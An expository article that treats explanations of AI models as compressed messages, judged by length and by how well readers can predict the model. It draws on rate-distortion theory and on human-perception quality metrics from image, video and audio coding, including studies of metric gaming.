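# Judging explanations of AI models by length and by how well people can predict the model from them

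## Explanations as compressed messages: the basic idea

An explanation of an AI model describes what the model does, or why, in a form a person can understand. It may be a list of the words that most influenced a decision, a few rules, a set of typical cases or a paragraph of prose. Researchers have many methods for producing explanations but no settled way of judging them. One approach uses an idea from data compression. A model's full behaviour is far too large to convey, so any explanation leaves most of it out and the reader has to infer the rest. This approach treats an explanation as a compressed message, which is good if it is short and still lets the reader predict what the model will do.

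Lossy compression discards part of the original, as JPEG does with pictures and MP3 does with recordings. The mathematics behind it, rate-distortion theory, began with Claude Shannon's papers of 1948 and 1959 and gives the smallest error possible for a message of a given length. Much, but not all, of this applies to explanations.

### Rate, distortion and R(D)

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans, and a clerk wants to send a colleague the model's decisions on 1,000 past applications. The list of decisions is the *source*. The *encoder* is the procedure that turns the list into a message, and the *decoder* is the procedure that turns the message back into a list. If the message is too short to hold every decision, the colleague's list will differ from the original. The *rate* is the length of the message in bits (a bit is one choice between two possibilities) divided by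 the number of decisions. The *distortion* is the average error under a stated scoring rule. For yes/no decisions, the usual rule is Hamming distortion, which scores a wrong entry as 1 and a right entry as 0, so the distortion is the share of wrong entries.

The rate-distortion function, R(D), is the smallest rate at which any encoder and decoder, however clever, can keep the average distortion at or below D. Put like that it looks impossible to compute, since there is no end of codes to try. Shannon showed that one can forget about codes and solve a much smaller problem about a single entry of the list:

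$$R(D)=\min_{p(y|x)\,:\;E[d(X,Y)]\le D} I(X;Y)$$

Here X is one of the model's decisions, Y is the colleague's version of it, and d(X,Y) is the error score. The minimum is taken over every way Y could depend on X, including randomly, that keeps the average error at or below D.

The quantity I(X;Y) is the *mutual information* between X and Y, and it rests on the notion of *entropy*. The entropy H(X) measures, in bits, how uncertain X is before anyone looks. A foregone conclusion has entropy 0 and a fair coin has entropy 1. For an event of probability p the formula is $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about X on learning Y:

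$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X|Y)$$

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. The reason it can serve as a rate, as Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, explains, is that anything Y reveals about X can only have come through the message. Minimising it means sending no more than the error budget requires.

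### A yes/no source worked through

Suppose the bank's model approves half of all applicants, and the colleague knows nothing that hints at which half. Then H(X) is 1 bit. Suppose also that a share D of the entries in the colleague's list are wrong, with D below one half. Because there are only two possible decisions, someone who has the colleague's entry and knows whether it is wrong knows the original decision. The uncertainty about X that remains after seeing the entry is therefore uncertainty about whether the entry is wrong, which is at most H(D) because errors have probability D. So I(X;Y) is at least 1 − H(D).

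This is only a floor, but Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, show that it is attainable: let the errors fall at random, equally often among the entries that read "approve" and those that read "refuse". So for this source

$$R(D)=1-H(D)$$

For comparison, the last column of the table gives the message length for the obvious method, which is to send some of the decisions exactly and let the colleague guess the others.

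| Share of errors | H(D) | R(D), bits per decision | Bits for 1,000 decisions, at the limit | Bits for 1,000 decisions, sending some and guessing the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.531 | 531 | 800 |
| 25% | 0.811 | 0.189 | 189 | 500 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the last two columns is surprising at first sight. If the decisions have nothing to do with one another, how can anything beat sending them one at a time? The trick is to describe the whole list at once. Clerk and colleague agree beforehand on a codebook of reference lists, and the clerk sends only the number of the reference list that comes nearest to the true one. There are $2^{1000}$ possible lists of 1,000 decisions. Any one reference list is within 250 errors of roughly $2^{811}$ of them. To have a reference list near almost every possible list, the codebook needs about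 $2^{189}$ entries, and picking one entry out of $2^{189}$ takes 189 bits. (At 1,000 decisions the true figure is a little higher; the limit is exact only as the lists grow without end.)

The message can be shorter when the model gives one answer more often than the other. If the model approves a share p of applicants, the formula becomes R(D) = H(p) − H(D), which reaches zero once the error rate D equals the share of the rarer answer. A colleague who knows that the model refuses 90% of applicants can write "refuse" on every line and be wrong 10% of the time without any message. At the bank whose model approves half its applicants, reaching the same 10% error rate takes 531 bits. So accuracy alone does not measure how much a message contributed.

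For every source of this kind, R(D) never rises as D grows, because a code with at most 10% error also meets a limit of 25%. R(D) is also convex, which means that between any two of its points the curve lies on or below the straight line joining them. To see why, take two codes and use each on half of the list. The mixture's rate and error are the averages of the two codes' rates and errors, and the best code with that average error needs the same rate or a lower one. The last column of the table is such a mixture, of a perfect code and an empty message, and R(D) lies well below it. Cover and Thomas give the formal version, which mixes the two rules by which Y depends on X. The mixture's distortion is exactly the average of the two distortions, while its mutual information is at most the average.

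Because the curve is convex, the early bits reduce the error most. The first 189 bits bring it down from 50% to 25%, the next 342 bring it to 10%, and removing the final 10 points takes another 469. A reader with only ten minutes to spare would more naturally ask for the least error at a given rate. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, call this the distortion-rate function, and they survey work that models human decision-makers as channels with a limit on the bits they can carry.

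### From codes to explanations

The same terms apply when the colleague predicts decisions instead of copying them out. The source is now the behaviour of the model under study (the *target model*) over a stated set of inputs. The explanation is the message, and the person or algorithm that produced it is the encoder. The decoder is the *reader*, the person or algorithm that predicts the target model's behaviour given the explanation. The rate is the length of the explanation, in bits or a substitute such as words, rules or features, and the distortion is the average error of the reader's predictions.

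This change involves two adjustments. First, we measure the length of the whole explanation rather than the length per decision, because a rule such as "refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income" is the same length whether it covers a thousand applications or a million. Second, the reader can normally see the application. In the worked example, the colleague could see no pattern in the decisions, which is the worst case for compression. A real model's decisions depend on its inputs, so a reader who has those inputs can sometimes work out thousands of decisions from a sentence or two.

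The set of inputs has to be stated because the error is an average over it. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, show how much this choice matters. If every possible input to a language model counts equally, a good explanation must predict what the model does with long strings of gibberish, but a quite different and probably much shorter explanation will do if the inputs are news articles to be summarized.

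Researchers already call low distortion in this sense *simulatability*. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses a definition in which a model is *simulatable* when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and simulatability is how well a reader can do this with an explanation's help. There are two kinds of test, both of which go back to *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). In *forward simulation*, the reader sees an input and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the reader sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts what the model will do when someone alters that input. Doshi-Velez and Kim intended readers to find an edit that changes the output themselves, whereas Hase and Bansal supply the edited input and ask only for the prediction, which is easier to run at scale. In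 the loan example, a reader doing forward simulation predicts whether the model will approve an applicant, and a reader doing counterfactual simulation predicts whether it would still refuse a refused applicant if her income were a third higher.

People more often ask whether an explanation is *faithful*, meaning true to what the model computes, or whether users like it. But the most faithful explanation would be a copy of the model. Holtzman and colleagues point out that for a model without randomness, a copy is the most informative description of its behaviour, yet having one doesn't help anyone understand the model. Ruling out the copy requires a penalty for length.

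Judging explanations by how much people like them has a different weakness. Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates and found that the students' ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped them in counterfactual simulation. A composite of four methods was among the best rated, but it did not clearly improve the students' predictions on either kind of data. With so few participants, the margins of error were around ten percentage points, so the study could have missed a modest gain. In coding terms, the composite was a longer message that did not measurably reduce distortion.

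Under this framing, a test score is one point on a curve of error against length. Suppose readers of a 30-word explanation correctly predict 80% of a model's decisions, and readers of a 300-word explanation made by another method predict 86% (the numbers are invented). These scores don't show which method is better, because both points could lie on the same curve. A fair comparison looks at error for explanations of equal length, or at length for explanations with equal error. Measuring both methods at several lengths is better still, since the method that does better with short explanations may do worse with long ones. The curve also needs a starting point, which is the accuracy of readers who get no explanation. Without it, any explanation will look good when the model's decisions are lopsided, as the bank's are.

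People who study summaries have reached the same position. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) defines a summary's rate as its length, measured consistently in words, lines or pages, and its distortion as the percentage of questions about the document that it leaves unanswered. The paper proposes comparing summarisation methods by their whole rate-distortion curves.

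### Where the framing comes from

No single paper founded this way of thinking, and the works closest to it differ on what does the decoding. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), the decoder is the classifier itself. A set of input features counts as relevant if the classifier's score stays nearly constant, on average, when random values replace all the other features. *Zorro* (2021), which deals with neural networks that take graphs as input, treats the explanation itself as the compressed signal and defines distortion as disagreement with the model's prediction on the complete input. Both are proper rate-distortion problems. But a set of features can pass this test and still be useless to a person, because the test checks whether the model can recover its own answer from them.

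Ganguly and Gupta's workshop paper *Machine Learning Explainability from an Information-Theoretic Perspective* (2022) treats the search for the best explanation method as a rate-distortion optimisation and calls the resulting test InfoExplain. The test is for gradient-based methods, which score each input feature by how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in it. It needs only the input features, the model and the explanations, so it takes few resources to run and uses no human predictions. *The Query Channel* (2026) studies explanations that an algorithm builds by masking parts of an input and observing the model's response, and it derives a limit on how much such queries can convey. Its decoder is a regression procedure.

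Holtzman and colleagues get to a similar place by way of *description length*, the number of bits needed to write something down under a stated code. What they call a behaviour is a rule that predicts some feature of a model's output from its input, for instance whether a language model will fall into repeating itself. The mutual information between the rule's predictions and the model's output is the amount by which the rule lets one compress that output. Their working definition of a good rule B for a model M is one that minimises

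$$|C(B)|+\alpha\,H(M|B)$$

The first term is the length of the rule under a code C. The second is α times the uncertainty about the model's output that remains once someone has the rule. A small α favours short, rough rules and a large α favours long, accurate ones, so increasing α traces a curve much like R(D).

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, cites InfoExplain and states the trade-off in its most general form. An explanation of a model f is a simpler function g that approximates it. Rao defines the *explanation error function* as the least error of any explanation of complexity k or below, and the *explanation complexity function* as the least complexity that gets the error down to a given level. Neither function ever increases, and each determines the other, as R(D) and the distortion-rate function do. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest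 computer program that computes g. It suits the problem in that it applies to single objects, such as a particular model, whereas entropy applies to a source that could have produced many different lists. It is a much more doubtful measure of what people can follow, because a program of a few lines can generate output that looks like noise to anyone who reads it. Rao still uses a cap on program length to represent human cognitive capacity, but lists finding measures closer to human cognition as an open problem. Rao also defines error as the difference between f and g, so measuring it doesn't require anyone to read g and make predictions from it.

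The work that puts actual people at the receiving end is Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. The *information bottleneck* is a close relative of rate-distortion theory. It looks for a compressed version Z of some features F that keeps as much information as possible about a quantity V one wants to predict, and as little as possible about everything else:

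$$\text{maximise}\quad I(V;Z)-\beta\,I(F;Z)$$

The factor β sets how heavily complexity is penalized. Replacing the first term with the error in predicting V from Z gives a rate-distortion problem, and Sanneman and colleagues measured that error in their study. They explained a reward function, the scoring rule that determines which actions an autonomous agent prefers, by grouping situations with similar rewards. They proposed that the complexity term should track a reader's mental workload and that distortion should track the reader's understanding, and they found both correlations in experiments with people. Jung (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Explainable Machine Learning*, had already argued that explanations must be fitted to users with different backgrounds, which in coding terms means that the best message depends on who decodes it.

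### Where the analogy is loose

Shannon's theorem shows that no code can have a rate below R(D), and that codes exist whose rates come as close to R(D) as one likes. The second result transfers badly to explanations because it holds for sequences of independent items that grow without limit, and short messages fall well short of it. Krishnamachari works out the smallest case, pairs of fair yes/no decisions with one bit to describe each pair. The best possible code uses half a bit per decision and has a 25% error rate, for which the limit is 0.189 bits per decision. With blocks of three decisions, from a source that answers "yes" 30% of the time, an optimal code that spends two bits on each block uses 0.667 bits per decision, where the limit is 0.475. An explanation is a single message, and nothing guarantees that any explanation of a given model comes close to the R(D) curve.

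The guarantee also assumes an ideal decoder, which holds the entire codebook and makes no mistakes. A loan officer could not use a codebook of $2^{189}$ lists, even though a proof can assume one. People read explanations in a language they already know, forget earlier rules by the time they reach later ones, and draw different predictions from the same paragraph. A longer message never makes an ideal decoder less accurate, since it can ignore the surplus, but it can make a person less accurate. Measured curves therefore may not have the shape of R(D). *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) shows that the ideal curve for summaries falls steadily and is convex, while a curve measured from a practical method may be neither.

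Cover and Thomas prove that no code with a rate below R(D) can keep the average distortion at D. This bound holds for every decoder, including a fallible reader. But it depends on the source, so a bound calculated for a reader who knows nothing about the decisions in advance is of little use for a loan officer with twenty years' experience, who may need no message at all for most of them.

R(D) limits the average error, and Cover and Thomas note that the theory does not apply directly to the largest error. A reader who correctly predicts 95% of a model's decisions may be wrong about the 5% that someone wanted explained. Rate-distortion theory accepts almost any measure of error, so the score can give those cases more weight, but somebody has to choose the weights before the test begins.

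## How image, video and audio coding learned to measure what people notice

Engineers in image, video and audio coding have worked for decades on how to measure error, because the obvious measures disagree with what people see and hear. They tested people under controlled conditions and built formulas that predict the results. Anyone who wants to score explanations without asking a person every time faces a similar problem, and can learn at least as much from how these formulas fail as from how they succeed.

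### Why squared error misjudges pictures

A greyscale picture is a grid of numbers, usually from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The *mean squared error* (MSE) of a compressed picture is the average squared difference between its pixels and those of the original. Engineers usually quote it in decibels, as the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR):

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

PSNR is MSE on a logarithmic scale, reversed so that a higher value means less error. It therefore ranks pictures exactly as MSE does. Halving the MSE raises the PSNR by about 3 dB.

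Suppose we add 10 to every pixel in one copy of a photograph, and in another copy we add or subtract 10 at random for each pixel. Every pixel in both copies is wrong by exactly 10, so both have an MSE of 100 and a PSNR of 28.1 dB. But the first copy looks like the same photograph, slightly brighter, while the second looks grainy, especially in smooth areas such as the sky. MSE is calculated from each pixel's error separately, so it isn't affected by whether the errors form a pattern.

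### Building the receiver into the codec

Designers of *codecs* (matched pairs of encoder and decoder) took human senses into account long before they had good formulas for quality. JPEG cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. The encoder divides the strength of each pattern by an entry in a *quantisation table* and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies that number by the same entry.

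In the standard's example table for brightness, the entry is 11 for one of the coarsest waves and 99 for the finest checkerboard. A coarse wave of strength 45 becomes 45/11, which rounds to 4, and the decoder restores it as 44. A checkerboard of strength 45 becomes 45/99, which rounds to 0, so it disappears. Losing either pattern would add the same amount to the squared error. The entries differ because people are much worse at seeing fine patterns than coarse ones.

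MP3 and AAC do something similar for sound, but the allowed error changes from moment to moment. A loud sound hides quieter sounds close to it in pitch, an effect called *masking*. For each short stretch of audio, the encoder estimates how loud an error can be in each frequency band before a listener would hear it, then rounds as coarsely as that limit allows. For example, if a 70 dB tone hides anything below 50 dB in its band (the figures are invented), the rounding noise has to be at least 20 dB below the tone. Each extra bit per sample lowers the noise by about 6 dB, so three or four bits are enough, compared with the 16 used on a CD.

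In MP3, the model of hearing is in the encoder, not the decoder, so engineers can improve it without changing anyone's player. Similarly, someone writing an explanation can allow for what readers will miss, but only if somebody has found out what that is.

### From ratings to formulas

The International Telecommunication Union's recommendation BT.500 sets out how to run a viewing test, including the lighting, viewing distance and rating scales. In a common version, viewers rate each clip from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the average is the clip's *mean opinion score*. In MUSHRA, a test for audio, listeners compare several versions of the same excerpt and score each from 0 to 100. One version is the unlabelled original, and another is deliberately dulled by removing everything above 3.5 kHz. Experimenters can discard the results of a listener who repeatedly gives the hidden original a poor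 score, because that listener is not hearing the differences.

Herb, Ramachandra Rao and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind for *Evaluating Video Quality Metrics for Neural and Traditional Codecs using 4K/UHD-1 Videos*. They encoded six short videos with four codecs at various resolutions and quality settings, which made 216 clips. Thirty people passed a vision test, sat at a fixed distance from a 43-inch screen and rated all the clips in random order, which took each person 45 minutes. The researchers then dropped anyone whose ratings correlated below 0.75 with the group average, which left 26 people.

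Five-point ratings are too coarse when the damage is barely visible. In *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression*, Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2025) instead showed people two compressed versions of an image and asked which differed more from the original. In most trials they made the differences easier to see by enlarging the images, doubling the pixel errors and flickering between each version and the original. They used a statistical model to convert the answers into *just noticeable differences*, units that each represent a barely visible change. They collected 96,200 responses from 459 online workers. Even with trap questions, their initial screening rejected 51 of the 98 batches of answers to the unamplified comparisons, compared with 46 of 600 for the amplified ones.

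Both studies judge people partly by how well they agree with one another, because there is no other standard for how good a picture looks. Tests of explanations have an advantage because researchers can check a reader's prediction against the target model's actual output.

No one can run such a test after every small change to an encoder. Engineers therefore use *perceptual metrics*, formulas that predict what viewers would say. SSIM, the structural similarity index, which Zhou Wang and colleagues published in 2004, compares small patches of the two pictures by their average brightness, their contrast and how closely their details line up. For a patch x of the original and the matching patch y of the copy,

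$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance and σ_xy the covariance between the patches. The small constants C₁ and C₂ keep the ratio stable when a patch is very dark or flat. Identical patches score 1, and the score for the picture is the average over its patches.

The two altered photographs get different SSIM scores. On a patch with mean 120 and standard deviation 20, adding 10 to every pixel gives an SSIM of 0.997, while the coin-toss grain gives about 0.90. The same grain scores about 0.40 on a nearly flat patch of sky (standard deviation 2) and 0.98 on busy foliage (standard deviation 50). SSIM therefore captures a visual form of masking that is not reflected in MSE, which is 100 in all four cases.

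LPIPS compares two pictures using a neural network already trained to recognise objects. It runs both pictures through the network, squares the differences between their activations at several layers, and adds up the results with a weight for each channel. The weights were fitted to people's choices about which of two distorted patches was closer to an original.

Netflix's VMAF combines several simpler measures and gives a score from 0 to 100. Li (2020), in *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, describes how it works. One ingredient, visual information fidelity (VIF), treats the eye as a noisy channel and compares two amounts of mutual information. The first is what the eye could learn about the original from the distorted picture, and the second is what it could learn from the original itself. For a single patch the ratio is

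$$\text{VIF}=\frac{\log_2\left(1+\dfrac{g^2S}{V+N}\right)}{\log_2\left(1+\dfrac{S}{N}\right)}$$

Here S is the variance of the original patch, N is noise in the eye, V is noise that the distortion added, and g is the factor by which the distortion changed the contrast. Compression blurs detail, which brings both g and the ratio below 1. VMAF computes VIF at four scales and adds a measure of lost detail and a measure of motion. A regression model that Netflix fitted to viewers' mean opinion scores combines these numbers into a single score.

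Because Netflix fitted VMAF to ratings, a fair test needs videos and viewers from outside the fitting data. The usual test is to correlate the metric's scores with people's. Over all their clips, Herb and colleagues found correlations with the mean opinion scores of 0.89 for VMAF, 0.75 for PSNR, 0.71 for SSIM and 0.65 for LPIPS. But when they compared the rank order of clips made from the same source video, PSNR had the highest correlation at 0.95, with VMAF at 0.94. A PSNR of 35 dB can look good in one video and poor in another, but this doesn't matter when the content stays the same. The result may also overstate how well PSNR works, because the researchers chose the encoder settings by their PSNR and the clips ran from 360p to 4K, so many of the differences were large. A stand-in for human predictions could have the same weakness, ranking explanations of one model well but being useless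 for comparisons between models.

Correlation with ratings is also a rather coarse check of a metric. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (2025) supplements it with artificial test patterns that vary one property at a time, such as contrast or fineness of detail, to examine how each metric responds.

### Comparing codecs by the bits they save

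With a quality score in hand, engineers compare codecs over whole curves. The standard summary is the *Bjøntegaard delta rate*, or BD-rate, which is the average difference in bitrate between two codecs at equal quality. Suppose codecs A and B need these bitrates (the numbers are invented):

| PSNR | Codec A, Mbit/s | Codec B, Mbit/s | B's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 dB | 1.0 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 36 dB | 2.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
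| 38 dB | 4.0 | 2.8 | 30% |
| 40 dB | 8.0 | 5.2 | 35% |

B uses 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 times as many bits as A. Averaging the logarithms of these ratios and converting back gives 0.72, so B's BD-rate against A is about −28%. In practice the codecs don't reach exactly the same quality levels, so the full method fits a smooth curve through each codec's points and averages the gap between the curves over the quality range they share.

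BD-rate makes it easy to state the effect of a design choice on compression as a single percentage. Herb and colleagues set their encoder for VVC, a recent video standard, to run 5.7 times faster than its slowest setting, which raised BD-rate by 6.6%. The average can mislead, because a codec that performs better than another at low bitrates and worse at high ones may score the same overall. The result also depends on the metric used to score quality. *Performance Analysis of Hardware-Accelerated 10-Bit 4:2:2 Encoding with Split-Frame Encoding* (2026) leaves VMAF out of its main BD-rate comparison because Netflix trained the metric on 8-bit video with less colour detail, and the test footage needed converting first.

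The same calculation would work for explanations, with words in place of bits and the share of correct predictions in place of picture quality. It would give the average reduction in words at equal accuracy, but it assumes that accuracy rises steadily with length. If longer explanations confuse people, two quite different lengths can give the same accuracy, and someone has to decide which one to use in the comparison.

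### What happens when people tune for the metric

A metric can agree well with viewers on ordinary compressed video and still fail once someone optimises for it. VIF, for example, can reward added contrast. Multiplying a picture's contrast by 1.5 raises g to 1.5 and leaves V at 0. If S is 15 times N, the picture then scores log₂(34.75)/log₂(16), or 1.28, while a perfect copy scores 1.

Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019), in *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, found this effect while testing VMAF for codec comparisons. They searched automatically for sharpening and contrast settings that would raise VMAF without changing SSIM much. On one time-lapse video, a contrast adjustment raised VMAF from 68 to 74, while SSIM fell from 0.88 to 0.86. The effect depended on the footage, and sharpening did not raise the score of a video that already had strong contrast.

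Some of this is legitimate. Netflix wanted VMAF to predict what viewers enjoy, and moderate sharpening can make a video look better. The trouble, as Li explains, is that the score tends to keep rising when the sharpening is overdone. It also spoils comparisons between codecs, because an encoder can sharpen the picture before compressing it. Netflix's answer was a variant called VMAF NEG, for "no enhancement gain". It caps g at 1 and puts a similar cap on the measure of lost detail. Li's scores for one frame of a test video, with VMAF's usual ceiling of 100 removed, show the difference:

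| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast boosted by histogram equalisation | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed with AV1, normal mode | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed with AV1, mode tuned for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The two versions of the metric rank the AV1 encodes differently. On two sets of videos with ordinary compression, NEG correlated with viewers' ratings as well as the original did. But it counts all enhancement as damage, including the kind viewers like.

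In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) then attacked both versions of the metric. They tuned a range of filters on 618 videos, and the most effective, a local contrast boost, raised VMAF by a median of 50% and a maximum of 218.8%. When the score rose by more than 50 points, the picture usually looked worse. When 114 people compared original and processed videos, they preferred the original 58.3% of the time, although the processing had raised VMAF by 46% on average. NEG was harder to raise, but a combination of sharpening and brightness correction still increased it by 5.9% on average and by up to 23.6%.

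The effect on codec comparisons can be large. Siniukov and colleagues cite work on an AV1 encoder in which optimising the compression alone cut the bitrate by 4.7%, while adding preprocessing cut it by 37.9% at equal VMAF, so most of the apparent saving came from altering the picture.

The human test also had a weakness. Viewers ranked the output of one filter, which compresses the range between light and dark, above the untouched original. They were choosing the more attractive picture, and the task didn't require it to resemble the source. Siniukov and colleagues therefore recommend combining people's preferences with a metric of similarity to the original.

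Netflix released a new version of VMAF in June 2026. Bampis, Li and colleagues explain in *VMAF v1* (2026) that at low bitrates the old version tended to score high-resolution video with compression damage above cleaner video at a lower resolution, which could annoy viewers. They attribute this partly to the measure of lost detail, which responds weakly to blocky artefacts, and added a measure of the damage that compression introduces. According to *vmaf neg*, a guide by the software company Fora Soft, the new version by default limits how much enhancement can raise the score.

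### Metrics and neural codecs

Newer codecs use neural networks to encode and decode, and their errors look different. Older codecs tend to leave visible blocks at low bitrates, while a neural decoder may produce a smooth, clean picture with some of the detail missing or wrong. A metric that engineers tested on blocks and blur may not work on these errors.

In 2025, Jenadeleh and colleagues tested 15 metrics on images from JPEG AI, a new standard based on neural networks, and from five conventional codecs. Most metrics overestimated the quality of JPEG AI images compared with people's judgements. The best metric overall, CVVDP, had a rank correlation with people's judgements of 0.96 across all six codecs but only 0.84 on JPEG AI images. VMAF NEG had a correlation of 0.92 overall and 0.96 on JPEG AI images, so the best metric overall was not the best choice for the new codec. *Evaluation of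 Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which metrics that agreed with viewers on traditional codecs often failed on neural ones.

Herb and colleagues, however, found no substantial difference in how well the metrics worked on two neural and two traditional video codecs. The two results are compatible because Jenadeleh and colleagues studied still images with damage near the limit of visibility, where small biases matter, while the video test included clips of plainly poor quality. Both studies are narrow, with five source images in one and six source videos in the other.

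Metrics match viewers' judgments less well for codecs that generate much of what the viewer sees. *Generative face video coding* sends a compact description of a speaker's face and movements, and the decoder draws the video from it. *Generative Models at the Frontier of Compression* (2025) finds that even the best metrics correlate with viewers' scores at only about 0.85 for such video, and that some clips with good metric scores look bad to people. Pixel-by-pixel measures do worse.

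Developers of neural codecs have responded by returning to human judgments. *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression* (2026) evaluates its codec with blind comparisons against a reference image and turns the votes into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. *VLIC* (2025) trains a codec with AI models as judges, but treats Elo scores from about 20,000 human comparisons as the gold standard and PSNR as its least important measure. When developers rely on metrics, they report several. *Adaptive Fused Prior Transfer for Controllable Generative Image Compression* (2026) uses four families of metrics, including some that measure how natural a picture looks without comparing it to the original.

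### Looking natural and being accurate

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that no metric could be good enough to make those extra measures unnecessary. They studied image restoration, in which an algorithm reconstructs a picture from a blurred or noisy version that has lost some information.

Their proof separates two things that people call quality. One is distortion, which compares each output with its original. The other, *perceptual quality*, is how far the algorithm's outputs, as a group, resemble real pictures, whatever the originals were. To make this precise, imagine a judge who sees a picture that is equally likely to be real or an output. The best possible judge is right with probability

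$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,d_{TV}$$

where d_TV, the *total variation distance*, is 0 when the outputs have exactly the same distribution as real pictures and 1 when the two never overlap. At 0 the judge can only toss a coin.

The conflict is easiest to see with squared error. Suppose a noisy digit could have been a 3 or an 8. The guess with the least expected squared error is an average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, which is a blur that looks like neither. Forcing the algorithm to pick a real digit doesn't solve the problem. Blau and Michaeli restored noisy images, some of digits and some originally blank, by always choosing the most probable original. As the noise grew, most of the guesses became blank, so the collection no longer looked like the data even though each guess was a possible original.

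Blau and Michaeli's theorem covers every measure of distortion, including SSIM and measures based on neural networks. As the limit on distortion tightens, the best attainable perceptual quality gets worse or stays the same. They found this conflict milder for measures that capture the content of a picture. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) says that, for codecs, minimising any distortion measure will produce artefacts on some data unless the compressed file allows perfect reconstruction.

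Perfect realism requires at most twice the minimum mean squared error (MSE), a loss of 3 dB in PSNR. An algorithm can stay within this limit by picking an original at random, with each candidate as likely as the evidence makes it. The true original and the pick are then two independent draws from the same distribution, so the expected squared difference between them is twice the variance of that distribution. The best guess is the distribution's mean, which has an expected squared error equal to the variance.

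Blau and Michaeli also plotted 16 image-enlarging algorithms on two measures, distortion and naturalness. None did well on both. Among the algorithms closest to the limit, those with lower distortion looked less natural. They recommend reporting both a distortion measure and a naturalness measure.

Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, brought the length of the message into the trade-off. Their *rate-distortion-perception function* adds a second condition to Shannon's formula:

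$$R(D,P)=\min_{p(y|x)} I(X;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad E[d(X,Y)]\le D,\quad \delta(p_X,p_Y)\le P$$

The new condition limits the difference between the distribution of originals, p_X, and the distribution of reconstructions, p_Y, to P, where δ is some measure of that difference.

They solve this exactly for yes/no sources, so their solution applies to the bank whose model refuses 90% of applicants. The list with "refuse" on every line has only 10% errors, but it doesn't look like the bank's real list because it contains no approvals. Without any message, the colleague can make it look right only by approving one applicant in ten at random. The colleague then wrongly approves 9% of all applicants and wrongly refuses another 9%, so 18% of the list's entries are wrong.

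A list with 10% errors and the right share of approvals takes at least 0.09 bits per decision, or 90 bits for 1,000 applicants. It is no more accurate than the list of refusals, so those bits serve only to get the share of approvals right.

*An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) reviews what others have proved since. If the whole sequence of reconstructions must follow the source's distribution, and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers, perfect realism exactly doubles the minimum squared error. The encoder can still be an ordinary one that minimises distortion, and only the decoder has to change. The same encoded message can therefore be decoded into a blurry picture or a sharp but less accurate one.

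### Plausible explanations

Part of Blau and Michaeli's argument about the trade-off between perceptual quality and distortion also applies to explanations, which can sound right and still leave readers unable to predict the model. They point out that a decoder could ignore the message and output random real photographs, which would have perfect perceptual quality but terrible distortion. Similarly, a program could write explanations without consulting the bank's model, telling every refused applicant that her debts were too high for her income, as refusal letters often do. If the model's decisions actually depend on postcode, applicants may find the letters convincing, but reading a hundred of them won't help anyone predict the next decision. Comparing readers' predictions with the model's decisions would reveal this problem, but asking readers to rate the letters would not.

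The theorem does not apply to whether an explanation convinces its reader. In this framing the decoder reconstructs the model's behaviour, so the theorem is about readers' predictions, not the wording of the explanation. Applied strictly, it gives only the result for the bank, that a reader with little information makes more errors if the predictions must include a realistic share of approvals.

Persuasiveness also lacks the fixed standard that the proof needs. In the theorem, realism means matching the source, so a perfect copy is perfectly realistic and the conflict disappears at zero distortion. But an explanation that lets readers predict every decision may still seem absurd to them if the model relies on something no loan officer would consider. If the model does weigh debts against income, the accurate explanation is also plausible, so there is no trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness.

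Experiments are needed to determine how often plausibility and usefulness conflict. Hase and Bansal found that students' ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them, which is evidence that how plausible an explanation seems can differ from how useful it is. A trade-off would be a stronger finding, because the more convincing explanations would have to produce worse predictions.

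## Testing whether people can predict the model

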